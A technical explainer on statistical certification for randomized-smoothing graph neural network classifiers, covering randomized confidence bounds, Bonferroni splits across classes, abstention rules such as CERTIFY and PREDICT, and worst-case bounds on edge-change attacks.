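For a unanimous vote the solution is (*α*/*w*)^(1/*n*), which removes the ceiling. But the improvement is usually modest. With 1,000 graphs and *α* = 0.001, half of all draws of *w* give a bound between 0.9931 and 0.9938. If *w* is below *α*, no probability satisfies the equation and the bound is 1.

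Voráček proves that the randomized bound's error rate is exactly *α* for every *p*. Suppose there are two samples, *α* = 0.05, and the true probability is 0.5. The ordinary bound is at most √0.05 ≈ 0.224, so it is never too high. The randomized bound is too high if both votes go to the class, which has a chance of 0.25, and *w* is below 0.05/0.25 = 0.2. These events are independent, so the error rate is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. In general, there is one count that would push the error rate above *α* if it always led to an error, so the draw decides whether it does.

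Voráček also proves that the randomized interval is optimal. For any value *q* below the true probability, no valid confidence interval, with or without randomness, rules out *q* more often. This matters because a lower bound that fails to rule out *q* is lower than it needs to be. The proof uses the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which gives the best way to decide between two hypotheses when the rate of false alarms is limited.

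*A Fuzzy Approach for Randomized Confidence Intervals* (Felix, Garcia and Sousa, 2025) compares the reasoning to packing a knapsack. Suppose we want to rule out *q* = 0.61 with ten graphs. The knapsack holds 5%, and each possible vote count takes up its probability under *q*. We pack the highest counts first because they favour a larger probability most strongly. Ten votes take up 0.7%, and nine votes take up another 4.6%, which is slightly too much to fit. The ordinary bound has to leave out the nine-vote result, so most of the space goes unused. The randomized bound fills that space by ruling out 0.61 in 94% of draws when the count is nine.

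### Objections to the extra draw

Randomized intervals have been available since 1950, but few practitioners use them. Kabaila gives two common objections: two scientists with the same data will get different intervals, and the difference comes from a random number unrelated to the question.

The first objection is weaker in randomized smoothing than in a clinical trial. Two operators who certify the same node already draw different noisy graphs and get different counts, so a certificate depends on chance with or without *w*. Thulin (2014), in *On split sample and randomized confidence intervals for binomial proportions*, replies to a similar defence that more computing can make the effect of chance as small as desired in other randomized statistical methods, but in a randomized interval the effect has a minimum size for each *n*. For Stevens's two-sided 95% interval, the draw of *w* can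 move the upper limit by 23% of the interval's average length after 2 successes in 10 trials, and by 4.5% after 40 in 200. But *n* is the number of patients in a clinical trial and the number of times the GNN runs in smoothing, where more computing can therefore increase *n* and remove most of Thulin's objection.

The second objection is harder to dismiss. When the vote is unanimous and *w* is below *α*, the operator receives a bound of 1 and can see that it is 1 only because of the draw. Such cases are rare enough to fit within the error allowance, so the guarantee over repeated runs still holds, but few people would want to rely on that particular certificate. An operator can also quickly repeat the draw until the radius looks good, which destroys the guarantee. Repeating the whole vote has the same effect but takes far more computation. Kabaila considers a remedy in which a trusted website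 issues the random number and permanently records who asked for it and for which project.

Other proposals avoid the separate draw. One takes the random number from the order in which the successes and failures occurred, but then the same votes in reverse order can give a different bound. Another reports a fuzzy interval, which assigns each candidate probability a degree of membership between 0 and 1 instead of including or excluding it. This keeps the good properties of a randomized interval without an arbitrary draw, but it doesn't give the single radius that a certificate has to state. *FRCI* (2026), an R package, computes both fuzzy and randomized intervals for binomial data.

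For graphs, the slightly higher randomized bound often gains nothing, because the radius is a whole number and grows only if the bound crosses the next threshold. For example, one kind of noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none. If an attacker adds three edges, all three are deleted in 51.2% of noisy copies, and those copies look just like noisy copies of the original graph. The top class therefore keeps at least 0.512 × *p* of the votes, which is a majority if *p* is above 0.977. With 250 noisy graphs and *α* = 0.001, a unanimous vote gives an ordinary bound of 0.973, just too low to certify three additions. The randomized bound is high enough in 38% of draws. If the operator plans for 292 graphs instead of 250, the ordinary bound is high enough after every unanimous vote.

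## How is the error allowance divided among the classes?

A Clopper-Pearson bound limits the probability of one class, but the smoothed classifier returns the most probable class, so a certificate has to compare the top class, A, with the runner-up, B. The two ways to make this comparison use the error allowance *α* differently.

The two-class rule computes a lower bound, *L*, at level *α* for only the top class, A, and assumes that a single rival holds all the remaining probability, 1 − *L*. The prediction is then safe if A keeps more than half of the votes after the attack. Cohen and colleagues used this rule for images. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) uses it for its main certificates and gives a tighter version in an appendix.

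For a detector with only the labels "fake" and "real", the assumption doesn't weaken the certificate, because the only other class gets every vote that A doesn't. With more classes, it can be far too pessimistic. Suppose a paper in Cora-ML gets 400 of 1,000 votes for one class and 100 for each of the other six. The first class is obviously ahead, but its lower bound is below 0.4, so the two-class rule can't certify anything.

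The multi-class rule also puts an upper bound on each rival's probability, and it only requires A to stay ahead of each rival. In this example, with *α* = 0.001, the leading class has a probability of at least 0.344 and each rival at most 0.139. The drawback is that several bounds must share *α*.

### A bound for every class

Let *C* be the number of classes and *k*꜀ the number of votes for class *c* on *n* noisy graphs. Wang and colleagues compute

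*L*_A = B(*α*/*C*; *k*_A, *n* − *k*_A + 1)

*U*꜀ = B(1 − *α*/*C*; *k*꜀ + 1, *n* − *k*꜀) for every other class *c*

*U*_B = min( largest *U*꜀, 1 − *L*_A )

The first two lines are the usual Clopper-Pearson bounds with *α*/*C* in place of *α*. The third line is the highest upper bound among the rival classes, capped at 1 − *L*_A. The cap uses none of the error allowance, because it is correct whenever *L*_A is correct.

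The method comes from *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing* (Jia, Cao and colleagues, 2019). They wanted to prove that a label stays among the *k* most probable ones, as in a list of search results, which depends on several rival labels at once. Statisticians already had methods for bounding all the probabilities of a multinomial distribution together, but Jia and colleagues found two well-known ones unsuitable. Goodman's method relies on a chi-square test that needs an expected count of at least five per class. ImageNet, a standard image collection, has 1,000 classes, and some of them get almost no votes even in a large sample. The method of Sison and Glaz gives only approximately 1 − *α* confidence, so the true confidence can be slightly too low. Separate Clopper-Pearson bounds at level *α*/*C* avoid both problems. Dividing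 the allowance this way is called the Bonferroni correction.

### Why the division is safe

The proof takes one line. Each of the *C* bounds is wrong with probability at most *α*/*C*, so

Pr[ at least one bound is wrong ] ≤ Pr[ first is wrong ] + … + Pr[ last is wrong ] ≤ *C* × *α*/*C* = *α*

The first inequality, the union bound, holds because a run in which several bounds fail counts once on the left and several times on the right.

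This argument holds even though the bounds aren't independent. Each noisy graph counts as a vote for only one class, so a run with too many votes for A tends to have too few for the others. Independence would only slightly reduce the limit on the chance of at least one failure. With seven independent bounds and *α* = 0.001, that chance would be at most 0.09996% instead of 0.1%.

With *C* = 7, *α* = 0.001 and 1,000 unanimous votes, the correction reduces the lower bound for the top class from 0.9931 to (0.001/7)^(1/1000) = 0.9912. A class with no votes has an upper bound of 0.0088, which is exactly 1 minus the top class's lower bound. The six extra bounds therefore add no information in this case, and the result is looser than under the two-class rule, which limits a rival to 0.0069.

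The loss is small because the ceiling depends only weakly on *α*. Dividing by 7 increases its distance from 1 by 28%.

### Two bounds are enough when the top class is fixed first

Dividing by *C* is safe, but it may not be necessary. Suppose the operator has already chosen A, for example from a small separate batch of noisy graphs. Let B be the most probable of the other classes. We don't know which class B is, but it is fixed and doesn't depend on the noise in the large batch.

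Now compute a lower bound for A and upper bounds for the rivals, all at level *α*/2. The lower bound for A is wrong in at most *α*/2 of runs, and so is the upper bound for B. By the union bound, both are correct in at least 1 − *α* of runs. We can't look up B's upper bound without knowing B, but we don't have to. The upper bound rises with the vote count, so the rival with the most votes has an upper bound at least as high as B's. Using that rival's bound is therefore safe:

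bound of the most-voted rival ≥ bound of B ≥ probability of B ≥ probability of every other rival

It doesn't matter how often the upper bounds for the remaining classes fail, because the argument doesn't depend on them. The argument also holds if the small batch picked the wrong class. B is then more probable than A, so A's lower bound can't exceed B's upper bound when both bounds hold.

Voráček gives the same argument in an appendix. The class with the second most votes may not be the true runner-up, but it has at least as many votes as the true runner-up, so its upper bound is high enough to cover both classes.

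The two shares don't have to be equal either, since the union bound only requires them to add up to *α*. The table compares four ways to allocate an allowance of 0.001 with 1,000 votes. The first pair of columns is for a unanimous vote, and the second is for a vote in which A gets 650, the runner-up 70 and five other classes 56 each.

| How *α* is spent | A, unanimous | Runner-up, unanimous | A, 650 votes | Runner-up, 70 votes |
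|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A (two-class rule) | 0.9931 | 0.0069 | 0.602 | 0.398 |
| One seventh per class | 0.9912 | 0.0088 | 0.594 | 0.104 |
| Half on A, half on the runner-up | 0.9924 | 0.0076 | 0.599 | 0.100 |
| 99% on A, 1% on the runner-up | 0.9931 | 0.0069 | 0.602 | 0.110 |

For the divided vote, bounding the runner-up matters far more than how the operator divides the allowance. Suppose one edge change can influence 20% of the votes, so A may lose 0.2 and a rival may gain 0.2. Under the two-class rule, A could drop from 0.602 to 0.402, which is below one half, so the node gets no certificate. With one seventh of the allowance per class, A could drop to 0.394 and the runner-up could rise to 0.304. A would still win, so the prediction is safe against any single edge change.

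The last row does almost as well as the best alternative in both cases. After a unanimous vote, the runner-up's own bound, computed with 1% of the allowance, is loose (0.0114), but the cap replaces it with 0.0069. Voráček tried different splits of the allowance on images and found no significant effect on the certified radius.

### When the same votes choose the top class

*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* calls the *α*/2 allocation erroneous, arguing that it wrongly relies on how the bounds depend on one another, and offers a multinomial distribution as a counterexample. This objection fails if the top class is fixed in advance, because the argument above uses two fixed bounds and assumes nothing about their dependence. The objection is stronger when the operator picks the top class from the same votes that produce the bounds, as in the paper's own comparison of all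 *C* classes.

The problem already appears with two classes and a single bound. Suppose both classes have a probability of one half, and the operator applies the two-class rule to whichever gets more of the 1,000 votes, with *α* = 0.001. The lower bound exceeds one half when that class gets at least 550 votes. A given class gets that many in 0.087% of runs, which is within the 0.1% allowance. But the operator picks whichever class reaches 550, so the procedure wrongly declares a leader in 0.17% of runs.

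With more classes, there are more lower bounds that can come out too high by chance. Suppose seven classes are equally probable and each bound has an allowance of *α*/2. A class whose lower bound is too high will usually also have the most votes, so the bound that the operator uses can be wrong in up to 3.5*α* of runs. This example is very unlikely to lead to a false certificate, because the class would need many more votes for its lower bound to exceed its nearest rival's upper bound. Still, the bounds no longer have the confidence that the operator stated, and the *α*/2 argument doesn't show that the certificate is safe.

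The simple fix is to give every class both a lower and an upper bound, since any class might turn out to be the chosen one or its strongest rival. That makes 2*C* bounds, or 14 for seven classes, each with an allowance of *α*/14. The lower bound after 1,000 unanimous votes then falls to 0.9905.

A more careful count reduces the number of bounds needed to *C* + 2. Every class still needs a lower bound, because any class might win the vote. Upper bounds are needed only for the classes with the two highest true probabilities. The winner's strongest rival is the most probable class, or the second most probable if the most probable class wins. If these bounds hold, the upper bound of the most-voted rival is at least the strongest rival's true probability.

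The formulas of Wang and colleagues use one lower bound and *C* − 1 upper bounds. In the original method of Jia and colleagues, the label to certify is an input, so no other bounds are needed. Wang and colleagues instead take the class with the most votes and assume that the smoothed classifier also returns it. Without that assumption, their allowance of *α*/*C* per bound guarantees a total error of at most (*C* + 2)/*C* × *α*. For Cora, with seven classes and *α* = 0.001, this is 0.13% instead of 0.1%. The true error rate is probably lower, but the union bound alone doesn't prove it.

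The simplest solution is to choose the top class from a small separate batch, as Bojchevski and colleagues do. They also divide *α* by *C*, which is stricter than necessary once the top class is fixed.

*Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) uses a statistical test on the first batch to identify the top class and the runner-up. It then computes Bonferroni-corrected bounds for these two classes from 100,000 fresh samples. If the test can't identify a runner-up, the method falls back to the two-class rule. The test may also pick the wrong runner-up, and the operator has to count that risk towards the total error. Taking the most-voted rival in the large batch avoids this risk because it doesn't require knowing which class is the true runner-up.

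*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* reduces the number of bounds by grouping classes. After a first batch of 100 samples, the top class and the runner-up each get their own group, and all the other classes share one. While the shared group has more votes than the runner-up, the procedure removes the group's most-voted class. It then divides the allowance by the number of groups, typically three to five on ImageNet, instead of by the 1,000 classes.

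This requires far fewer than 1,000 bounds. But the first batch has also fixed the top class, so two bounds at *α*/2 would be enough. They can never do worse than the group bounds, because each has a larger error allowance and the most-voted rival can't have more votes than the group that contains it.

### Which rule certifies more?

Bojchevski and colleagues point out that the multi-class rule is guaranteed to be at least as good as the two-class rule only if both use the same lower bound for the top class. In that case, a separate bound on the runner-up can only lower the probability that the operator has to assume for it. But the correction lowers the multi-class rule's bound for the top class, so the two-class rule sometimes certifies a larger radius.

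One experiment compared the rules on Cora-ML, using a GCN, a million samples and *α* = 0.01. The multi-class rule certified a larger share of the nodes at most radii, and its share was 0.012 higher on average over the radii, or about one node in 80. The two-class rule did better at large radii, by around 0.15 at the most extreme ones. The experiment changed the node features, not the edges, so the exact figures may not carry over to attacks on the graph structure.

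The pattern probably does carry over, because it follows from the ceiling on the top class's lower bound. Only nodes with nearly unanimous votes can have a large radius, and for them that lower bound determines the radius, while separate bounds on the rival classes help little. With a million samples and *α* = 0.01, the ceiling is 0.9999954 under the two-class rule and 0.9999934 after dividing *α* by seven.

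The same effect occurs with edge noise. In the earlier example of three added edges, a unanimous vote on 292 noisy graphs was enough under the two-class rule. That number rises to 321 with an allowance of *α*/2 per bound and to 374 with *α*/7.

The opposite extreme is an input whose votes are spread over many classes. Voráček compared the rules on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes, with heavy Gaussian noise. The average certified radius was 0.50 with the two-class rule and 0.61 with the multi-class rule. These radii are distances between images, so they don't translate into numbers of edges. The multi-class rule gains most when the top class has a low probability, and when that probability is below one half, only the multi-class rule can certify anything.

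*Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* found the same dependence on noise. The two-class rule did better with little noise, when the votes mostly agreed, while dividing *α* by the number of classes did better with more noise, despite the stricter bounds. The grouping method came close to the better of the two at both noise levels.

An operator who fixes the top class first can largely avoid this choice by assigning 99% of the allowance to the top class and 1% to the runner-up. Because of the cap, the result is never worse than the two-class rule with an allowance of 0.99*α*. This smaller allowance lowers the ceiling by only about 0.00001 for 1,000 graphs. When the votes are spread out, the runner-up still gets a useful bound of its own.

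Another option is to bound the difference between the two probabilities directly. Liang (2025), in *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing*, merges all classes except the top two into one, then searches for the smallest margin that could plausibly have produced the observed lead. This avoids combining the worst cases for A and B, which may be unable to occur together. On CIFAR-10, the method certified more images than separate bounds did when the sample was small, but the results converged as the sample grew. The size of the gain is hard to judge because Liang describes the separate bounds inconsistently, dividing *α* by the number of classes in the algorithm but by two in the formula. Graph certificates usually rest on 10,000 samples or more, so bounding the margin directly would probably improve them little.

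## When does the classifier abstain, and what does abstention mean?

The procedure abstains on a node when the votes don't establish which class the smoothed classifier *g* predicts. The decision to abstain doesn't use the true label. If the base classifier votes "real" for a fake post on every noisy graph, the procedure returns "real" rather than abstaining, because *g* predicts "real".

Operators can choose between three rules, which sometimes disagree about the same votes.

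**CERTIFY**, the two-batch procedure of Cohen and colleagues, returns a class and a radius. It applies the two-class rule and abstains unless the lower bound on the candidate class's probability is above one half. With probability at least 1 − *α*, it either abstains or returns a class that *g* predicts everywhere within the stated radius.

**The multi-class rule** abstains unless the top class's lower bound exceeds the highest upper bound among its rivals.

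**PREDICT**, also from Cohen and colleagues, returns a class but no radius. It draws one batch, takes the two classes with the most votes, and ignores all the other votes. Let *k*_A and *k*_B be the two counts and *m* their sum. If A and B were equally probable, each of the *m* votes would be like the toss of a fair coin. PREDICT computes how often a fair coin would give a split at least this uneven, in either direction:

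p-value = 2 × Pr[ *k*_A or more heads in *m* fair tosses ]

It returns A if the p-value is at most *α*, and otherwise abstains.

PREDICT is useful because it can work with far fewer samples than CERTIFY. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per image for PREDICT with 100 samples and 110 seconds for CERTIFY with 100,000.

### Three votes under the three rules

Suppose there are 1,000 noisy graphs, seven classes and an error allowance of 0.001, and the votes outside the top two classes are split evenly among the other five. The multi-class rule assigns one seventh of the allowance to each bound.

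| Votes for the top two | Lower bound, two-class rule | Bounds for the top two, multi-class rule | p-value in PREDICT | Rules that return a class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 and 250 | 0.401 | 0.393 and 0.302 | below 10⁻¹² | Multi-class, PREDICT |
| 450 and 350 | 0.401 | 0.393 and 0.406 | 0.0005 | PREDICT |
| 380 and 330 | 0.333 | 0.325 and 0.386 | 0.07 | None |

With 450 votes against 250, the top class is clearly ahead, but CERTIFY abstains because its bound allows a single rival to hold all of the 0.599 probability left after the top class's lower bound. The multi-class rule bounds the rival's probability from the rival's own vote count, so it returns a class.

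With 450 votes against 350, the separate bounds overlap, so they allow both classes to have a probability of 0.40. In that case, the top class must have received more votes than expected and the runner-up fewer. The multi-class rule allows for the worst case of each, using only a seventh of the allowance per bound. PREDICT uses the whole allowance to test whether two equally probable classes could plausibly have produced this lead. When the top two classes share 800 votes, PREDICT needs a lead of about 95, while the multi-class rule needs 114. Fixing the top class in advance and giving each bound half the allowance narrows the overlap but doesn't remove it. The lower bound for the top class is then 0.398 and the upper bound for the runner-up is 0.401.

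### Why PREDICT can ignore the other classes

If a vote goes to either A or B, the chance that it goes to A is *p*_A / (*p*_A + *p*_B), where *p*_A and *p*_B are the true probabilities. For a given *m*, the count *k*_A therefore follows a binomial distribution with this probability, regardless of how the remaining votes are split. The probability is one half if A and B are equally probable, and lower if A is less probable than B.

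PREDICT chooses the two classes after seeing the votes. The two-sided test needs no further correction for this choice, however many classes there are, as Hung and Fithian (2016) proved in *Rank Verification for Exponential Families*. A Bonferroni correction might seem necessary because, with seven classes, any of the six wrong ones could win by luck.

Their main example is a poll of 890 Iowa Republicans in 2016, in which Donald Trump had about 276 votes, Ted Cruz 214, and the rest were spread over eleven other answers. A fair coin tossed 490 times gives a split this uneven with probability 0.006. At the 5% level, this is enough to conclude that Trump led the whole field, not only Cruz. (PREDICT would abstain on the same counts at *α* = 0.001.)

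The proof has four steps:

1. Suppose class W wins the vote. To conclude that W is the most probable class, we have to reject, for every rival, the hypothesis that the rival is at least as probable as W. The conclusion is therefore only as strong as the weakest of these comparisons, the one with the largest p-value.
2. Each comparison must take into account that W won. Fix the combined count of W and the runner-up, as well as all the other counts. If W and the runner-up are equally probable, W's count is distributed symmetrically around half of their combined count, and W wins when its count is in the upper half. Given that W won, a lead of this size is therefore twice as likely as it would be otherwise. Doubling the one-sided p-value gives the two-sided one.
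3. The comparison with the runner-up has the largest p-value, so it is the only one that needs checking. Hung and Fithian prove this for a family of distributions that includes vote counts.
4. If a wrong class wins, the test therefore returns it with probability at most *α*. Only one class can win in each run, so the overall error is at most *α* times the chance that any wrong class wins.

In the last step, the six wrong classes' chances of winning add up to at most 1, so adding more classes can't raise the error above *α*.

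### What PREDICT guarantees

Cohen and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, PREDICT either abstains or returns the class that *g* predicts. This probability is over all runs, including abstentions, so with *α* = 0.001 the returned classes can be wrong far more often than 0.1% of the time. If two classes have almost the same probability, PREDICT returns a class in at most about 0.1% of runs, and nearly half of those answers are wrong.

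*Robust and Accurate* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2022) restates the guarantee more loosely, as 1 − *α* confidence in the class that PREDICT returns. It also describes the p-value as one-sided, which would halve it. The theorem would then no longer guarantee an error below *α* when there are more than two classes.

*Selective inference is easier with p-values* (Sood, 2024) shows that Hung and Fithian's original proof also has a gap, because it doesn't handle tied counts correctly. Their calculation doesn't account for the fact that each class in a three-way tie broken at random has only a one-in-three chance of being declared the winner. In an example with three very small samples, the error rate given that a particular class wins exceeds the stated level. Cohen and colleagues' proof relies on this conditional error rate.

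The practical effect is probably tiny with 1,000 votes, where exact ties for first place are rare. The error probability also has a simple limit that doesn't depend on the theorem. PREDICT can return a wrong class only if that class beats the true top class in the pairwise test, which has a probability of at most *α*/2 for each wrong class. The total error is therefore at most *α* with three classes, two of which are wrong, and at most 3*α* with seven.

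To avoid the problem entirely, an operator can pick the candidate from a separate small batch, as CERTIFY does, and compare it with its most-voted rival in the large batch. A one-sided test at level *α* is then enough. To pass the test, a wrong candidate must also beat the true top class, which can't have more votes than the most-voted rival. The probability that a wrong candidate passes is therefore at most *α*, with or without ties.

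### When more noisy graphs would help

If the true probabilities behind the vote of 380 against 330 are 0.38 and 0.33, the classes are far enough apart to distinguish, but 1,000 graphs are too few to do it. With 3,100 graphs, PREDICT would return a class in about half of all runs. The multi-class rule would need about 4,800 graphs to do the same.

The number of graphs PREDICT needs grows with the inverse square of the gap between the top two class probabilities. For probabilities of 0.36 and 0.35, it would need about 77,000 graphs for the same chance of an answer, and for 0.3551 and 0.3549, nearly 200 million. If the two probabilities are exactly equal, *g* has no unique top class.

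When the vote is 450 against 250, the top class's true probability may be about 0.45. If it is, CERTIFY will almost always abstain, and sampling more graphs only makes abstention more likely. The operator has to switch to the multi-class rule instead.

Cohen and colleagues measured how often PREDICT abstains on ImageNet, using their lowest noise level there and *α* = 0.001. It abstained on 12% of the images with 100 samples, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000, so most of the abstentions at 100 samples were due to the small sample. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples raised the share of correctly classified images from 65% to 69%, and the share of misclassified ones from 23% to 30%. The smoothed classifier therefore misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT abstained with 100 samples.

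Abstention is usually more common in certification than in prediction, according to *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019). The paper also found that its models, which were trained on images altered to mislead the smoothed classifier, abstained substantially less often during certification than those of Cohen and colleagues.

### Abstention and a radius of zero

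For images with Gaussian noise, any lower bound above one half gives a positive radius. On a graph, the radius is a whole number of edges, so the procedure can return a class with a radius of zero. Suppose the noise deletes each edge with probability 0.8 and adds none, and a class gets 600 of 1,000 votes. Its lower bound is 0.551, so CERTIFY's rule returns the class. If an attacker adds one edge, we can guarantee only 0.8 × 0.551 = 0.44 of the votes. That is less than half, so the vote establishes what *g* predicts on this graph but not that the prediction would stay the same after a single edge change.

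The main GNN papers state when a node has a certificate, and an operator can derive an abstention rule from that condition. If an attacker can't change any edges, the two-class rule of Bojchevski and colleagues matches the condition in CERTIFY, and their multi-class rule reduces to comparing the top class's lower bound with the upper bounds of the other classes.

The theorem of Wang and colleagues requires the lower bound for the most-voted class to be at least as high as the upper bound for the runner-up. When the bounds overlap, the theorem doesn't apply and the node has no certified radius. Wang and colleagues don't describe abstention as a separate outcome, but an operator who follows their method should abstain on such nodes. Returning the most-voted class would rely on their assumption that *g* predicts it, which hasn't been confirmed from the votes.

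### How abstentions are scored

An abstention counts as a failure in certified accuracy, just like a wrong answer. Cohen and colleagues count a test input as a success at a given radius only if CERTIFY returns the correct label and certifies at least that radius. An abstention also lowers the certified ratio, which doesn't depend on the true label.

Accuracy is calculated over the whole test set, including nodes on which the procedure abstains. If it labels 700 of 1,000 nodes correctly, mislabels 200 and abstains on 100, its accuracy is 70%. Dividing by only the 900 nodes it labeled would give 78%, and an operator could raise that figure by making the procedure abstain on more of the difficult nodes.

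Even the accuracy at radius zero depends on the abstention rule. Horváth and colleagues tested a smoothed ImageNet classifier on 500 images, using 100,000 samples each for PREDICT and CERTIFY. PREDICT gave the correct label for 57.2% of the images and CERTIFY for 55.4%. Since the sample sizes were equal, the gap probably comes mostly from images whose top class was clearly ahead but had less than half of the votes.

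Wang and colleagues define certified accuracy at a given radius as the share of test nodes that the smoothed classifier labels correctly and whose certified radius is at least that large. Nodes with overlapping bounds clearly don't count toward certified accuracy at a radius of one or more edge changes. At radius zero, the definition doesn't specify whether a correct but unconfirmed label counts, so two implementations could report different accuracies even without an attack.

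Experiments with real attacks need a different convention. *Robust Privacy* (2026), which uses smoothing to limit what a model's outputs reveal about its inputs, counts abstentions when it reports certified radii. But its model always returns a label in tests of attacks that try to reconstruct inputs or copy the model. Otherwise an attack might fail only because the model abstained, which would make the defence look better than it is. For attacks on a GNN, the clearest approach is to report wrong labels and abstentions separately.

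### An attacker can force abstentions

A certificate guarantees that *g* keeps its prediction within the radius, but not that a finite sample will confirm that prediction. Cohen and colleagues point out that an attacker within the radius can still lower the top class's probability to just over one half and raise the runner-up's to just under it. PREDICT will then abstain most of the time.

Suppose "fake" has 95% of the votes under uniform noise of 0.3. The exact worst-case calculation, which is sharper than the earlier pairing argument, shows that four edge changes could reduce its share to about 53%, but no lower, so the smoothed classifier still predicts "fake". But with 1,000 noisy graphs and *α* = 0.001, PREDICT needs at least 553 votes to return "fake". At a true probability of 0.532, that happens in only about 10% of runs, and PREDICT abstains in the other 90%. With 10,000 graphs, it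 would almost always answer. The 53% figure is the worst case over all possible base classifiers, and an attacker would still have to find four edge changes that do that much damage.

Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the top class stays ahead by a margin. With 1,000 sampled graphs, a two-class detector answers in 99.9% of runs only if the top class has a probability of at least 0.60 after the attack. With 10,000 graphs, the threshold falls to 0.53. The operator therefore has to accept a smaller radius or run the GNN more times per prediction.

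### What a system can do with an abstention

The damage from a forced abstention depends on how the platform handles the post. If the platform leaves a post up whenever its detector abstains, forcing an abstention is as good for the attacker as a "real" label. If the platform removes the post, an attacker can use the same method to suppress real news. Sending these posts to human fact-checkers avoids both problems when there are few such posts, but an attacker may be able to force more abstentions than the fact-checkers can review.

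When the classifier abstains, returning the most-voted class keeps the service running, and the answer will often be right. But that answer lacks the error guarantee, so the system should mark it as unconfirmed.

Falling back on the ordinary GNN when *g* abstains can undo the protection, even though the ordinary GNN is usually more accurate without an attack. An attacker could stay within the certified radius, force an abstention, and then fool the ordinary GNN. The system would then return the wrong label, even though the certificate for *g* would still be true.

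Horváth and colleagues designed a safer combination for images, called ACES. A selector assigns each image to either the smoothed classifier or an ordinary network. The selector is also a smoothed classifier with its own certified radius, and ACES reports the smaller of the two radii. Within that radius, an attacker can't make the selector switch the image to the ordinary network. If the votes don't establish the selector's choice, ACES returns a class only when both models agree on it, and otherwise abstains.

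In one setting on ImageNet, ACES labelled 80.0% of unattacked images correctly, compared with 57.2% for the smoothed classifier alone. But its certified accuracy at a radius of 1.0 (a distance between images) was lower, at 28.2% compared with 42.2%, because the selector sent more than half of the images to the ordinary network, whose answers have no certificate.

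## How many edge changes can a separated vote withstand?

The lower bound *L* limits how small the top class's probability can be on the given graph. A certificate must also limit how small that probability can become on an attacked graph, and the operator can't sample every such graph. The pairing argument gives a crude bound by matching identical copies of the given and attacked graphs.

With uniform noise of 0.3 and 95% of the votes for "fake", it guaranteed 55% after one added edge. The new edge appears in 70% of the attacked graph's noisy copies, and for the vote to fall to 55%, the base classifier would have to vote "real" on at least 40 of those 70 percentage points. But the noise also adds that edge to 30% of the clean graph's copies, which look just like the attacked copies that have it. "Real" would therefore have had at least 4/7 × 30% ≈ 17% of the votes before the attack. It had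 only 5%, so the vote cannot fall to 55%.

If all of that 5% falls on copies with the edge, a sixth of those copies are classified as "real". After the attack, copies with the edge make up 70% of the total, so "real" gets 11.7% of the vote and "fake" gets 88.3%.

### The classifier that loses the most votes

To extend this reasoning to any number of changes, Lee and colleagues turn it into an optimization problem. Let *X* be a noisy copy of the clean graph and *Y* a noisy copy of the attacked graph. Among all classifiers *h* that vote for the top class, A, with probability *L* on the clean graph, find the one that votes for A least often on the attacked graph:

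*ρ*(*L*) = min Pr[ *h*(*Y*) = A ], subject to Pr[ *h*(*X*) = A ] = *L*

The GNN votes for A with probability at least *L* on the clean graph, and *ρ* never falls as *L* rises. The GNN therefore votes for A on the attacked graph with probability at least *ρ*(*L*), whatever its architecture or weights. Under the two-class rule, the prediction is safe if *ρ*(*L*) exceeds one half for every attack within the budget.

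We can find the worst classifier by comparing what each noisy graph *z* adds to the two votes. A vote for A on *z* adds Pr[*X* = *z*] to the clean total, which must reach *L*, and Pr[*Y* = *z*] to the attacked total, which should be as small as possible. The worst classifier therefore votes for A on graphs in decreasing order of the likelihood ratio, Pr[*X* = *z*] / Pr[*Y* = *z*], until the clean total reaches *L*. If the last group of graphs with equal ratios would push the clean total past *L*, the classifier votes for A on only part of that group.

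This greedy choice is optimal by the Neyman-Pearson lemma, which Wang and colleagues prove for binary vectors. Let *t* be the ratio at which the greedy classifier stops. Any other classifier with the same *L* must move some A votes from graphs with a ratio of at least *t* to graphs with a ratio of at most *t*. Suppose the moved votes have total probability *m* under *X*. Their total probability under *Y* is at most *m*/*t* before the move and at least *m*/*t* after it, so the move can't lower A's probability on the attacked graph.

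The worst-case classifier is the best possible hypothesis test for whether a noisy copy came from the clean graph or the attacked one. It votes for A on copies that look like they came from the clean graph and against A on the others.

### Only the changed entries matter

For Cora-ML, the greedy procedure can ignore nearly all of the differences between the possible graphs on 2,810 nodes, so it does not have to sort every graph individually.

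The noise acts on each entry independently, so the likelihood ratio is a product with one factor per entry. Where the clean and attacked graphs agree, the noise acts on both in the same way and the factor is 1, so the ratio depends only on the entries that the attacker changed.

Suppose the attacker adds *r*ₐ edges and deletes *r*_d, which makes *r* = *r*ₐ + *r*_d changes. For any noisy graph, let *q* be the number of changed entries on which it differs from the clean graph. Bojchevski and colleagues prove that the likelihood ratio is

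*η*(*q*) = [ *p+* / (1 − *p−*) ]^(*q* − *r*_d) × [ *p−* / (1 − *p+*) ]^(*q* − *r*ₐ)

It depends on *q* but not on which of the changed entries differ. One more difference always multiplies the ratio by

*p+* *p−* / ( (1 − *p+*)(1 − *p−*) )

whether the attacker added or deleted the edge in question. This factor is below 1 whenever *p+* + *p−* is below 1, so the ratio falls steadily as *q* goes from 0 to *r*. All possible noisy graphs therefore fall into *r* + 1 regions of constant ratio, and the regions are already in the right order. (If the two probabilities add up to exactly 1, every ratio is 1. If they add up to more, the order is reversed.)

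We also need the probability of each region. On the clean graph, *q* counts how many of the changed entries the noise happens to flip. Each of the *r*ₐ absent edges flips with probability *p+* and each of the *r*_d present ones with probability *p−*, so

Pr[ *X* in region *q* ] = Σⱼ C(*r*ₐ, *j*) *p+*ʲ (1 − *p+*)^(*r*ₐ − *j*) × C(*r*_d, *q* − *j*) *p−*^(*q* − *j*) (1 − *p−*)^(*r*_d − *q* + *j*)

where *j* is the number of flips among the absent edges. This is a Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with unequal chances. With a single flip probability it becomes the ordinary binomial. Dividing by *η*(*q*) gives the region's probability on the attacked graph.

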